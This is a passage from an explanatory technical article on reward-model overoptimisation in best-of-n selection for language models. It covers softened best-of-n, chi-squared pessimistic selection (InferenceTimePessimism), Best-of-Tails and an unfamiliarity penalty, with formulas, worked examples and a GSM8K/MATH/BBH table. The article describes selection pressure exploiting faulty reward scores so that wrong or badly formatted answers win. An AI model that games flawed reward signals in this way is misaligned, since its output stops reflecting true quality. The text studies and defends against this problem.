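The left-hand side is the rate at which the winner's true reward changes with n, so it is zero at a peak. For softened best-of-n, the condition is that score and true reward have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Selection is strong enough once the higher-scored outputs in that group no longer tend to be better.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 outputs for one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and true reward in the top 5%. With its best setting, softened best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The comparison favours softened best-of-n, because ordinary best-of-n could have avoided much of the loss with a smaller n.

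Solving the equation can also mislead a developer, because it holds at low points as well as at peaks. In the earlier counterexample, where accuracy falls and then recovers, a solver could return the worst budget. They can avoid this by comparing the estimates for every n that the labelled pool covers.

### Pessimistic selection

Setting the strength of a cap or a softer rule requires labels. Because very high scores may be wrong, pessimistic selection limits how much any score can raise an output's probability. Huang and colleagues do this by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the average squared weight. The same quantity appears in the earlier bound on overstatement from squared error, so penalising it limits the harm that a given average error can do.

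If the penalty is λ/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by

$$w=\max\left(0,\;1+\frac{S-\nu}{\lambda}\right)$$

where ν is a constant that makes the weights average 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, not exponentially as it does under the KL penalty. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million output with a faulty score of 20, the KL-penalised policy with λ = 1 produces that output 99.6% of the time. The chi-squared version makes it only about 20 times as common as before, or 0.002% of outputs. The two values of λ aren't directly comparable, but λ would have to fall to about 0.002 before the faulty output reached even 1%.

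Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this policy by accepting or rejecting sampled candidates at random. They prove that its guarantee doesn't worsen as the number of candidates grows, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the aim is to match a policy that draws evenly from the best 1% of outputs, and the reward model's mean squared error is 0.0036, their lower bound implies that every method falls short of that policy by at least 0.15 on some problem.

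In tests on school-level maths, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains. However, the method is overly cautious. Yu, Wu and Block, who also co-wrote the original paper in Block's case, observe in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n in most of the published comparisons. A developer must also choose how strong to make the penalty. Gui and colleagues couldn't include the method in their comparison because the public data lacked the language model's output probabilities.

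Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to be cautious only where necessary. For each prompt, their method chooses a setting a between 1 and 2 and gives a candidate with score S the weight

$$w=\left(1+(a-1)\frac{S}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

When a = 2 the weight is linear, and as a approaches 1 it becomes the exponential e^(S/λ). To choose a, the method scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the top candidates approach the maximum. With K top candidates, it calculates

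$$\hat\kappa=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1-S_{(K+1)}}{1-S_{(i)}},\qquad a=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}$$

where S₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score. Suppose the top four scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the fifth is 0.80. Then κ̂ is 1.17, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the setting is a = 1.92, close to the fully pessimistic rule. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but they mean that many scores lie near the maximum, not that the noise produces enormous errors.

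In tests on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates, the method reached higher true reward than the pessimistic rule and avoided the declines seen with best-of-n. Its main attraction is that it needs no labels.

But *Best-of-Tails* relies on scores alone, which can't separate excellent answers from faulty ones. The spread of top scores has the same weakness, and it failed as a predictor in Gui and colleagues' tests. The theory behind *Best-of-Tails* also compares upper limits on the loss, and the rule with the lower limit may not have the lower actual loss. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, that scores in several clusters can distort it, and that the formula for *a* is a rule of thumb.

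### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to individual outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical outputs. If the prediction is poor for a new output, that output is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a penalty from its score. Unlike a cap, this can move a bad output down the ranking while leaving good ones near the top.

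A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and the small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best budget and at n = 512. BBH-Hard contains difficult reasoning problems outside mathematics.

| Candidates ranked by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH, best n | MATH, n = 512 | BBH-Hard, best n | BBH-Hard, n = 512 |
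|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

At n = 512, the combined score did far better than the reward model alone on GSM8K. Compared with the reward model at its best budget, it gained only 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and about one point on MATH and BBH-Hard. On those last two tests, the penalty alone did better than the combined score, so adding the reward model made the results worse.

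Some of the improvement may come from the penalty lowering the rank of badly formatted answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, and the penalty moved that answer from near the top of 1,000 candidates to near the bottom. If the reward model checked the format, there might be fewer errors for the penalty to correct.

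Scoring each output takes two extra network passes, which can run in parallel with the reward model. Larger versions of the small network predicted the activations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they could also predict the activations for unusual outputs. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network removed most of the benefit.

The penalty uses unfamiliarity as a sign of error, so it can reject an original solution and accept a common mistake. It might therefore miss the code failures in Gui and colleagues' tests, where the highest-scored wrong programs were mostly well presented and may have looked familiar.
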